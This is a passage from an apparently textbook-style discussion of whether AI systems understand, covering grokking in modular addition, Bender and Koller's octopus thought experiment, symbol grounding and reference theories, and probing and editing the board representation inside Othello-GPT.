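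At 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP gives no answer, while EQUATION gives one that is about 6% too high. Someone who holds an ability-based account can therefore also prefer EQUATION, if the ability includes handling new cases. The two accounts then give the same ranking for different reasons.

A small change to LOOK-UP makes the ranking less secure. If it estimated missing values by drawing a straight line between neighbouring entries, it would answer 29.8 metres at 2.5 seconds, which is closer to the truth than EQUATION's answer. One new case is therefore not enough to distinguish a formula from a well-filled table, but a change of conditions distinguishes them better. On the Moon, where there is no air and g is about 1.6, an engineer could correct EQUATION by changing one number but would have to measure every entry in LOOK-UP again. EQUATION cannot make that correction itself, so even this advantage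 comes from its structure rather than from anything it does unaided.

The further requirements that Chen and colleagues discuss do not clearly favour either system. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct causal link to real falls, but that link may support an understanding only of those falls, not of gravity. There is no reason to think that either system has any experience, so requiring experience doesn't distinguish them.

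### A network that changed from memorising to computing

LOOK-UP and EQUATION are imaginary, but researchers have watched a real network change from something like the first into something like the second. The network learned addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on such problems first memorise their examples and much later, often suddenly, begin to solve new ones. They named this grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it by forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

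In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on about 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right and almost all the others wrong, much as LOOK-UP would.

The method it eventually learned treats each number as a position on a circle. An ordinary clock with twelve hours shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them by the rules for adding angles:

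cos(270° + 210°) = cos 270° × cos 210° − sin 270° × sin 210° = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5

sin(270° + 210°) = sin 270° × cos 210° + cos 270° × sin 210° = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 120°, the position of 4 on a clock, where 9 + 7 = 4. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this position and outputs the highest-scoring one. The number 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1.

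On a circle of 113 numbers, neighbours are only about 3.2° apart, so the number next to the right answer would score 0.998 and the network could easily pick the wrong one. It avoids this by using five circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. On one, the angle is 41 times as large, so the neighbour's score falls to −0.65. The network adds up each number's scores, and the right answer has the highest total because it scores 1 on every circle.

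Nanda and colleagues found the circles by breaking the network's weights down into waves of different frequencies, as one can break a chord down into notes. Only five frequencies were strong. To check that the network used them, the researchers tested it with different frequencies removed. Removing any of the five ruined its performance, whereas removing all the others improved it slightly.

They also used this technique to follow the change during training. Removing the five frequencies should disrupt computed answers but leave memorised ones intact. Without these frequencies, performance on the training pairs first improved and then got worse, as the network came to rely on computing the answers. With only the five frequencies left, performance began to improve well before the complete network could solve new pairs, so its sudden success on them came at the end of a gradual change. The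 network memorised its examples, developed the method for computing answers alongside them, and then lost the memorised answers because its training penalised large weights and the method needed smaller ones.

Later work supports this explanation but complicates the idea that success on new problems reveals the mechanism. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had made the change would go back to memorising if its training continued on few enough examples, because a short list takes little to store. Their experiments confirmed this. In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks solve new modular additions differently, starting by averaging the two positions on the circle, so two networks can give the same answer to every sum by different methods.

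Unlike Block's machine, a complete lookup table for addition modulo 113 is something anyone could build, because it needs only 12,769 entries. It would answer every question about that addition correctly, so someone who thinks that understanding is nothing more than performance has to say that the table understands it as well as the network does. Asking both to add modulo 114 would not distinguish them, because neither could do it, so the only way to tell them apart is to examine how they work inside.

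Beckmann and Queloz discuss the view that large language models in effect approximate Block's machine. They grant that the models memorise some passages word for word and use many shallow rules of thumb, but argue that the models also contain mechanisms that unify many facts under one principle. They think it is better to ask which mechanism produces a given answer than whether the model as a whole retrieves or understands. A small network trained on one kind of sum can show that training sometimes replaces retrieval with computation, but not how often this happens in a language model.

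### Understanding as compression

In "Understanding as Compression" (2019), Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that someone understands a thing better the more useful information they can generate about it from a short, accurate representation. On his account, the tables lack a short representation. A formula for falling objects is short and covers any number of times, whereas a table grows with every case. A complete table for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, but the rule fits in a sentence: add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. Block's table is the extreme case, with no compression.

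The meaning of compression is less obvious for a network. Nanda's network had the same number of weights, more than 200,000, before and after it learned the method, so by that measure it was always bigger than the complete table. But the shortest description of what the weights do can shrink. Beckmann and Queloz report that estimates of this kind of complexity typically fall when a network changes from memorising to generalising.

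The obvious objection is that a program can easily compress information without understanding it. A ZIP program can shrink an encyclopedia to a fraction of its size and restore every word, but it cannot answer questions about the contents. Wilkenfeld can reply that his view requires useful information, not just a smaller file. But restoring the text is useful to a reader, so he has to say which uses count. If the answer is predicting, explaining and solving problems, then his view relies largely on abilities, and Chen and colleagues accordingly class it as a hybrid of the two core accounts.

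Shortening a representation can also remove what an explanation needs. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a forest fire that could have been started by lightning, arson, an unattended campfire or a faulty power line. "One of these four" covers every possibility in a single explanation, but doesn't tell us why this forest burned. Compression is therefore a better guide to what is wrong with a table than to what makes something understand. It explains why a longer list of falls adds so little, but a short formula may still leave out the cause.

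### The six questions

1. Neither LOOK-UP nor EQUATION observes anything, because other people supplied the measurements and the formula. EQUATION arguably envisages, since it works out falls that nobody has measured. LOOK-UP can only return what somebody recorded.

2. Both hold a model in Berrisford's sense. The table stands for particular times and distances, and the formula stands for how distance depends on time. His definition gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

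3. Both decode their models to produce an answer, but like the dictaphone they do nothing further with it. Connecting either one to a machine that catches falling objects would change this, and would change it equally for both.

4. A wrong entry in the table is an error only because somebody meant it as a record of a fall, and the same is true of the formula. The addition network has a slightly better claim to errors of its own, since its mistakes during training shaped its weights. But people chose the task and decided which answers counted as right.

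5. This question separates the two most clearly. LOOK-UP fails at any time it has not stored, while EQUATION gives reasonable answers until air resistance becomes important. The trained network can add thousands of pairs it has never met, but only modulo 113.

6. If understanding requires experience, neither system understands falling objects, and the difference between them doesn't matter. If it does not, EQUATION has the better claim, though it is a claim to understand one relation between two quantities.

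## The octopus on the telegraph cable: learning meaning from text alone

The network that learned to add modulo 113 never had to connect its numbers with anything outside arithmetic, but a word like "coconut" refers to a kind of fruit. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, and people disagree about whether that can teach them what the text is about. The best-known argument that it can't is a thought experiment about an octopus.

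### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, on neighbouring desert islands, who find telegraphs joined by an underwater cable and begin to exchange messages. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and he learns to predict how B will answer A. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

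The octopus manages small talk well, since it only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similarly worded messages, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, but the octopus can't help.

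Bender and Koller think that the octopus fooled A for so long because A was the one making sense of its messages. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this tendency linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that the term implies only that such an impression can be stronger than the evidence for it, not that it is always mistaken.

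The argument behind the story depends on a definition. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Bender and Koller write this relation as

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand e is to work out i. When someone says "Open the window!", the intention concerns an actual window. A system that only predicts text receives a great many expressions and no intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has nothing from which to learn the pairs. More text would only supply more expressions.

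Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained only on the code of all the Java programs on GitHub, then asked to predict a program's output. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which specify the right output for a given input. Bender and Koller granted that a system could learn something about meaning from these tests, but only if its developers equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This concession also bears on ordinary text, which is full of questions next to their answers and plans next to reports of how they turned out. If a system can learn to use such passages without special equipment, then form contains evidence about what lies outside it.

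Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they typed the bear emergency into GPT-2 in 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and catapults. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively, because Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained on text prediction alone, and these chatbots were also trained on people's ratings of their answers and often on images. In a 2022 survey of 480 people who work on language processing, conducted by Julian Michael and colleagues before ChatGPT's release, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense.

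### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

A precursor to the octopus thought experiment appears in "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters would lead only to other strings, in what he called a merry-go-round. He pointed out that codebreakers can sometimes decipher an unknown language from texts alone because they already have a language and experience of the world. The symbol grounding problem is how any symbol can mean something to the system that uses it, rather than only to people who interpret it.

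Unlike Searle, Harnad thought engineers could solve the problem. He proposed connecting some symbols directly to the senses, through traces of objects' shapes and the features a system uses to sort objects into kinds. The other symbols could then get their meaning from words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise a zebra on first seeing one. In 2016, Harnad and several colleagues calculated that someone would need to know about 1% of the words in a dictionary to learn all the others from definitions.

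Harnad has since applied this to language models. "Language Writ Large" (2025) denies that ChatGPT understands anything, because none of its words has a direct connection to the senses. On this view, ChatGPT and the octopus both have a very good dictionary but lack the grounded 1%. Harnad is still surprised by how much ChatGPT can do. He suggests that it benefits from the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, and that in a large enough body of text, the arrangement of the words may come to resemble the arrangement of the things they describe.

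### Meaning as a role among other states

Bender and Koller assume in their story that the meaning of "coconut" depends on a connection to coconuts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject that assumption in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They think human concepts get their meaning largely from their roles, or relations to other concepts. Meaning differs from reference, the link between a word and the thing it picks out. "Unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns, and "the morning star" differs in meaning from "the evening star" although both refer to Venus.

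On this theory, the octopus could know a good deal about what "coconut" means. His internal state for the word might lead him to expect that coconuts fall from palms, contain liquid and do damage when thrown. If so, that state has much the same role as the islanders' concept. But Bender and Koller's octopus seems to lack such states, because he treats a message about coconuts and rope like any message about mangoes and nails. Piantadosi and Hill hold that to settle the matter for a language model, one has to examine how its internal states are related, because a description of its training is not enough.

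A critic will reply that a web of relations needs something to tie it to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that indefinitely many such webs could be coherent, and ask what makes one of them fit our world. A system would be extremely unlikely to acquire the right one by chance. Piantadosi and Hill can say that the model got its web from people who live in the world, but then those people's contact with coconuts helps give the model's words their meaning. Some philosophers accept this and say that meaning has two components, a role inside the head and a link to something outside it.

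### Borrowing reference from other speakers

A word's link to the world can be very indirect. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because some people in his community could tell the two trees apart. Philosophers call this view externalism because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head.

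Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. In one of their examples, Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She has never had contact with the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and her only belief about him is false, but it is still about him. A language model's words also come from a community that uses them to refer, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer too.

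It would follow that the octopus refers to coconuts when he sends the word "coconut", since he got the word from people who had handled them. If a loose branch happened to tap out the same letters on the telegraph key, the letters would refer to nothing, because they would lack that history.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that externalism alone doesn't lead to this conclusion. Lucy can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him or about how names work, and her intention may be what connects her word to him. She only has to intend to mean whoever other people mean by the name. The octopus might manage this if he realised that the signals stand for things, but nothing in the story indicates that he does. For a language model, this explanation risks being circular, because an intention is itself about something, and the theory was supposed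 to explain whether the model has any states that are about something.

Membership of a community also involves obligations. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that speakers commit themselves to what they say, and that others can challenge them and hold them to it. A model's sentences circulate among people as anyone's do, but only people decide whether the sentences are correct and answer for the consequences. Fenoglio thinks that greater ability would not change this. As an objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, the argument would also rule out a three-year-old who asks where Grandma is, yet she refers to her grandmother while being answerable for very little. The argument is more useful as a reminder of how little reference requires. Lucy refers to Peano though she understands almost nothing about him, so the octopus could refer to coconuts and still be unable to help anyone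 build a catapult.

### A function acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for meaning in the model's internal states, which are vectors, or long lists of numbers. The vector grounding problem is Harnad's question applied to these vectors. Researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and sensory images, links between words and other words, and the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these explains how a representation comes to be about anything in the world, because each connects it with other representations that need the same explanation. They call the missing connection to the world referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only this kind matters but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

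Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution draws on teleosemantics, the theory that explained how the bee's dance has meaning. In a later blog post with the same title, they state two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, even if a long chain of causes connects the two. Evolution, learning or training must also have kept the state because it carried that information.

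A model can meet the first condition indirectly, by learning from text written by people who see and handle coconuts, much as people learn about quarks or ancient cities. To argue that a model can also meet the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot helpful and accurate. Suppose someone asks a model whether coconuts float, and the training rewards true answers. The reward then depends on what coconuts do in water, so the training strengthens states that carry this information, and those states acquire the function of carrying it. If such a state later leads the model to say that coconuts sink, the state has failed to perform that function, which means it can misrepresent.

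The octopus learned to predict B's messages, so the function of his states may only be to track messages. But he could stay on the line after the catapult failure and change his advice each time A reported that something had snapped. He would then keep the states that helped with real ropes. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone is sometimes enough to give states the function of tracking the world, as with the network in the next case, which has to keep track of the board to predict moves in a board game.

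Fine-tuning complicates this because raters reward what they believe to be true. If they all shared a mistake about coconuts, training would favour the mistaken answer. A state that survives training might have the function of tracking coconuts or of tracking raters' opinions, and selection favours both equally where opinion and fact agree. The frog's response to flies and pellets raises the same problem. The problem is less serious when a computer program checks the answers, as in training on mathematics and coding, because a mistake isn't rewarded just for being widely shared.

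Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, asked how this differs from engineers adjusting the internal states of an ordinary feedback controller until it behaves successfully. A supporter of the theory could accept the comparison and say that a heating controller's running sum of errors represents the leak in a house and nothing else. Kryszak's remark that people judge success in both cases is harder to dismiss, because it means that a model's standard of error may still come from its makers, as RoboBee's did.

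*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they make no claim about whether models understand anything. We would gain intentionality, which requires less than understanding.

In "Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality" (2024), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod applies Ruth Millikan's theory to words, because he thinks theories of thought are the wrong place to start. People keep copying the word "coconut" because it has helped speakers and hearers deal with coconuts, so the word has a function of its own, much as a heart does. A model's output contains further copies of the word, which can inherit that function even if the model has no thoughts. On this view, the octopus's messages mean what they would mean if B had sent them. The result is plausible,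 but it credits the octopus with no more than RoboBee had, whose dances also belonged to a long line of successful signals.

### Colours, directions and cities recovered from text

Several of these theories depend on how much of the world's structure a network can recover from text. Some evidence on this predates language models. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the locations of the fifty largest American cities from how their names occur together in newspapers. Nearby cities tend to appear in the same stories, so the text contains approximate information about where they are.

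Coelho Mollo and Millière review the experiments that followed. Liétard and colleagues (2021) used the internal states of several language models to try to predict the GPS coordinates of cities and which countries share a border. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple linear formula could estimate the latitude and longitude of tens of thousands of places from the internal states of Llama 2, a model trained on text.

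Colours have a geometry too. Screens specify a colour by the strength of its red, green and blue light, so red is (255, 0, 0), orange is (255, 165, 0) and bright green is (0, 255, 0). The distances between them are

red to orange: 165

red to green: √(255² + 255²) ≈ 361

Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 some colour names with their codes, then asked for the codes of other colours. It did well, which suggests its internal arrangement of colour words resembles the arrangement of the colours. Abdou and colleagues (2021) had found a similar match with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. Patel and Pavlick also drew small worlds out of text characters and showed GPT-3 what a few direction words meant there. It could then use related words in worlds it had not seen, but smaller models could not.

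A 2025 study by Qihui Xu and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* shows more clearly where text falls short. It compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of language models. The ratings matched well on qualities that have little to do with the body, such as how pleasant or emotionally exciting a thing is. They matched less well on how it looks, smells or feels, and least well on which parts of the body people use to deal with it. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings of visual qualities. Text therefore seems to carry plenty of information about a flower's associations but much less about what it is like to hold one.

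Another study from 2025 comes close to carrying out one of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. They had imagined giving a system a large body of text and a large, unconnected collection of photographs, then asking it to point out the dog. They called the test ridiculous because nothing in the training data links the word to the picture. Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers tried to find such links from structure alone. They measured the distances between categories in a vision model and between the names of those categories in a language model, then searched for the pairing that made the two sets of distances agree best. For many small sets of categories, the pairing was right far more often than chance would explain. They looked for sets that were likely to work, so the method is a long way from learning a vocabulary, but the link that Bender and Koller thought was missing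 can sometimes be found.

### When one structure fits several things

A state may match the structure of a domain and still leave open which domain it represents. Suppose the octopus has learned that north, east, south and west form a ring, in which north is next to east and west and opposite south. Of the 24 ways to assign the four words to the four real directions, eight fit everything he knows, because turning the ring or flipping it over preserves all the relations. GPT-3 showed the same flexibility when Patel and Pavlick rotated their small worlds so that each direction word stood for a different direction. It could still work out the remaining words from a few examples, which fixed the ring's orientation.

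Most language is less symmetrical than a compass. If the octopus also learns that the sun rises in the east, only two of the eight assignments remain, and learning that polar bears live in the north leaves one. The octopus must also match "sun" and "polar bear" to things in the world, but each new word brings more relations, and a large enough set of relations may fit the world in only one way. This is presumably why pairing words with pictures works at all.

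In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper problem, against Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the world. Given enough objects of any kind, one can define relations among them with any structure one likes. A web that fits coconuts, palms and ropes would therefore also fit a suitably labelled collection of pebbles. One can rule out the pebbles by insisting on relations that occur in nature, such as causes and real distances, rather than ones made up for the purpose. History can rule them out too. Cracks in a wall that exactly match the streets of Paris aren't a map of Paris, because nobody drew them from the city or uses them to find their way. Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly treat structure as one ingredient of content, alongside causes and history.

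### Whether reading is a way of observing

Berrisford's definition requires a thinker to observe or envisage phenomena, and it isn't obvious which of these the octopus does. The octopus certainly observes electrical pulses. If observing extends to whatever caused the pulses, it also observes coconuts, because A saw them, decided to mention them and tapped out the message.

People can observe things through some chains of this length. An astronomer who studies a table of numbers from a space telescope is observing a galaxy, although the numbers look nothing like one. But the telescope records whatever light reaches it, whereas A reports what she noticed, believed and thought worth mentioning, or she may be lying. A historian who reads about the Battle of Hastings relies on reports like A's, and nobody would say that the historian has observed the battle.

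It seems better to say that a reader decodes what others have encoded and uses the result to envisage what they were describing. This doesn't weaken the case for calling the octopus a thinker, since the middle reading of the definition requires only observing or envisaging, not both. But Berrisford says that sender and receiver rely on a shared language, and nobody gave the octopus the code. If he only matches new messages to old replies, he isn't decoding anything and has no model of coconuts to use. If he has worked out that coconuts are heavy, that ropes stretch and that a longer arm throws farther, he is envisaging a catapult. He also passes Berrisford's practical test of understanding when his advice makes A's catapult work, even though A has to build it.

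### Adding a camera or a robot arm

Harnad proposed grounding symbols by connecting them to the senses, and many current models take images as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime, and a network trained to predict what comes next in millions of these recordings. The network would learn to associate the sound of a football with the sight of one and the movement of a kick, though like the octopus, it would have received only records of other people's interactions with the world. Its words would be richly linked to sensory states, but those links would not determine what the sensory states are about.

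This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that adding pictures is enough to solve the problem. It is weaker against Harnad, who wanted a robot that could pick out, sort and handle the things its words named. Such a robot can make mistakes about those things, such as picking up a stone when it was reaching for a coconut.

However, Coelho Mollo and Millière deny in their blog post that a finished language model's words would gain any new meaning if someone connected it to a robot and had it turn requests into commands for a separate control system. They contrast this with vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, instructions, the positions of the robot's joints and its movements. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully. If the octopus had an arm on the beach and learned from catapults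 that fell apart in it, his word "rope" would have a history of success and failure with ropes, and he would no longer need A to tell him how the catapults had performed.

### The six questions

1. The octopus observes signals. He envisages coconuts if he has put together some idea of them from the messages, but he doesn't observe them. A language model trained only on text is in the same position.

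2. The story leaves it open whether he has a model of the islands or only of the messages. Real networks trained on text do contain arrangements that match the layout of cities and the similarities between colours, and their match with what things feel like is poorer.

3. Whatever he has learned guides his replies, so he does better than the dictaphone. Recovering a city's location from a network's internal states, however, doesn't show that the network uses it. Showing that requires changing the states, as researchers did with Othello-GPT.

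4. While he is only predicting B, his errors are errors about messages. Training that rewards true answers gives a model a claim to errors about the world, but people choose the rewards. A robot that learns from dropping things has a better claim.

5. Bender and Koller's octopus fails as soon as the conversation turns to catapults and bears. Language models have got much further than that with new situations, so on an ability-based account they now understand a good deal that the octopus did not.

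6. Harnad's demand for a connection to the senses can sound like a demand for experience, but a robot might recognise coconuts without feeling anything. If understanding does need experience, the octopus presumably has some, since he cut the cable because he was lonely. None of it is experience of coconuts, and a language model may have no experience at all.

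## Othello-GPT: a board position found inside a network

Testing whether a network uses the information in its internal states is easier with a board game than with a map of cities. The moves determine the position exactly, so researchers can work out what a model of the game should contain, look for it inside a network, change it, and check whether the network's next moves fit the changed position.

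### A network trained on lists of moves

Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. Trapped discs change colour, and later moves may change them back, so working out a disc's current colour from a list of moves takes some work.

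In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such lists. Its vocabulary consisted of the 60 squares that start empty, and its training set was 20 million games in which a computer had chosen legal moves at random. The team never gave it the rules or showed it a board, and nothing in its input stated that C4 is next to B4.

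In games it had not seen, the trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy with random weights. A version trained on a much smaller set of human tournament games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check for memorisation, the team trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%. Othello-GPT is therefore not a lookup table of games like Block's table of conversations.

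### Reading the board with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately to read information from a network's internal activity. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activity, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, and about 26% of the time on the untrained network.

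*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes failed. The network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its reading every turn, which it can't do. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose from 75% to as much as 99.6%.

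### Why a probe alone can mislead

A powerful probe might score well by reconstructing the board itself, even if the network had not, because the list of moves contains everything needed to do so. Similarly, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a language model's internal states contain the same amount of information about a sentence's structure as the sentence itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that Li's more complex probes reconstructed the board themselves. Two results count against this. Those probes did poorly on the untrained network, and Nanda succeeded with linear probes, which are too simple to work out which discs a move traps.

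A score also means little without something to compare it with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that all the available information allows. In Othello the ceiling is 100%. For a floor, one can guess the commonest state of each square at each stage of the game, which Nanda and colleagues found to be right 61.8% of the time. The linear probes then cover these fractions of the distance from floor to ceiling:

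black and white: (75.0 − 61.8) ÷ (100 − 61.8) ≈ 0.35

mine and yours: (99.6 − 61.8) ÷ (100 − 61.8) ≈ 0.99

A score of 75% is only about a third of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. The fraction would be even smaller with a stricter baseline that used knowledge of which squares are occupied, since anyone can tell that by checking whether they appear in the list of moves.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that even a one-layer network contains linear information about the board, but that only deep networks use it to make predictions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a similar result outside Othello. In one test, an ordinary linear probe had about a tenth of the error of a probe whose training penalised large weights. Yet changing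 the network's activity along the ordinary probe's direction had almost no effect on the output, while changing it along the less accurate probe's direction mostly had the expected effect.

### Changing one square

Li and colleagues tested for use by changing the stored state of a single square, an intervention. Suppose that black has opened with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. The centre of the board then looks like this, with letters for rows and numbers for columns:

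| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | | |
| **C** | | | black | |
| **D** | | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | |
| **F** | | | | |

White can legally play C4, C6 or E6. C6 is legal because it traps the black disc on D5 diagonally between itself and E4. Suppose someone edits the network's activity until the probe reads D5 as white. On the edited board, C6 traps nothing, but B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each traps a black disc next to D5. If the network uses its stored board, it should stop predicting C6 and start predicting the three new moves, even though the list of moves it received has not changed.

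No legal game can produce the edited board, since playing C5 always turns D5 black. Half of the team's 2,000 test cases used impossible boards like this, which could not have appeared in the network's training. For each case, the team took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the possible boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the impossible ones.

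The team made each edit by adjusting the activity in small steps, and repeated this at several successive layers. If they changed only one layer, the next could restore the old colour, because it still received activity from before the edit. Nanda and colleagues found they could simply add a fixed pattern of numbers for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Their edits averaged 0.10 errors when changing a disc's colour and 0.02 when erasing one.

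### When an internal state counts as a representation

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for deciding when a probe has found a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises them: the system's internal activity must carry information about the property in question, the system must use that information, and the activity must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. We can check each criterion for D5.

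| Observation | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Before the edit, the probe correctly reads D5 as black | Information |
| After the edit, the predicted moves fit a board with white on D5 | Use |
| The edited state indicates white, although the actual moves put black there | Misrepresentation |

Misrepresentation is the hardest of these to establish. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, Dretske held that a state can carry information only if that information is true. Something besides information must therefore determine what the edited state is supposed to indicate. On the theory used to explain the meaning of the bee's dance, training would determine this, because it kept such states for helping the network predict legal moves. Someone who rejects that theory can accept the experiment's results and still say that the edited state is an error only in the researchers' view.

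Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature, and misrepresentation isn't one of them. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

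Yetman measures information by how much knowing a state R reduces the entropy of a feature z:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

If a disc is equally likely to be "mine" or "yours", its entropy is one bit. A state that allows a correct reading 99% of the time leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so it carries about 0.92 bits. But information is common, and Yetman's other conditions exclude most of it from counting as representation. A street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the printing works, yet it doesn't represent the ink for someone who uses it only to find their way. A map doesn't have to bring success either, since it is still a map when someone always holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost.

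The edits to D5 are relevant to exploitation and causal role. The evidence of robustness comes from the new games, the missing openings and the impossible boards.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers representations that work by sharing a structure with what they represent. In a rat's brain, certain cells are each active in a particular place, and cells for nearby places are strongly connected. Structural matches like this are easy to find, so Williams argues that a match can give a state its content only if the system exploits the match in a way that explains its success at a task. The rat would meet this condition if it used the connections to plan a route.

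The warning applies to one match that Li and colleagues found. When they plotted the weights of their probes, neighbouring squares tended to lie close together, roughly in the shape of a board. But probes of the untrained network produced a jumbled version of the same grid, and the team didn't test whether Othello-GPT uses this arrangement. The stored disc colours are much better candidates for representations, because the edits show that the predictions depend on them.

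### Later tests

Researchers have since extended this work to other games and networks. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that linear probes can also read chess positions from networks trained on chess moves, and that editing the positions encoded in a network changes the moves it predicts.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. With the full set of random games, each model's next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, but error rates rose to about 3–6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. They then looked for a simple mapping to align one model's internal states with another's. The best similarity score was 97.2%, and they concluded that the models had learned the same board.

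The comparison supports this less than it seems to. It used models trained on only 20,000 games, and the two with the highest score, Bart and Mistral, chose illegal moves about a third of the time on random games. Evidently, two networks can have very similar internal states even if neither has learned the game well. The comparison also involved no edits, so it doesn't show that either model uses what the two have in common.

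Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, returned to the original network and measured the total probability it assigns to illegal moves, instead of checking only its top prediction. This total grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The network's most likely move is almost always legal, but its predictions separate legal from illegal moves less exactly late in the game. Cao and colleagues also trained probes that could tell legal from illegal moves, and a move onto an occupied square from one that traps no opposing discs. They left for future work whether these distinctions affect the network's predictions.

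### A board built from rules of thumb

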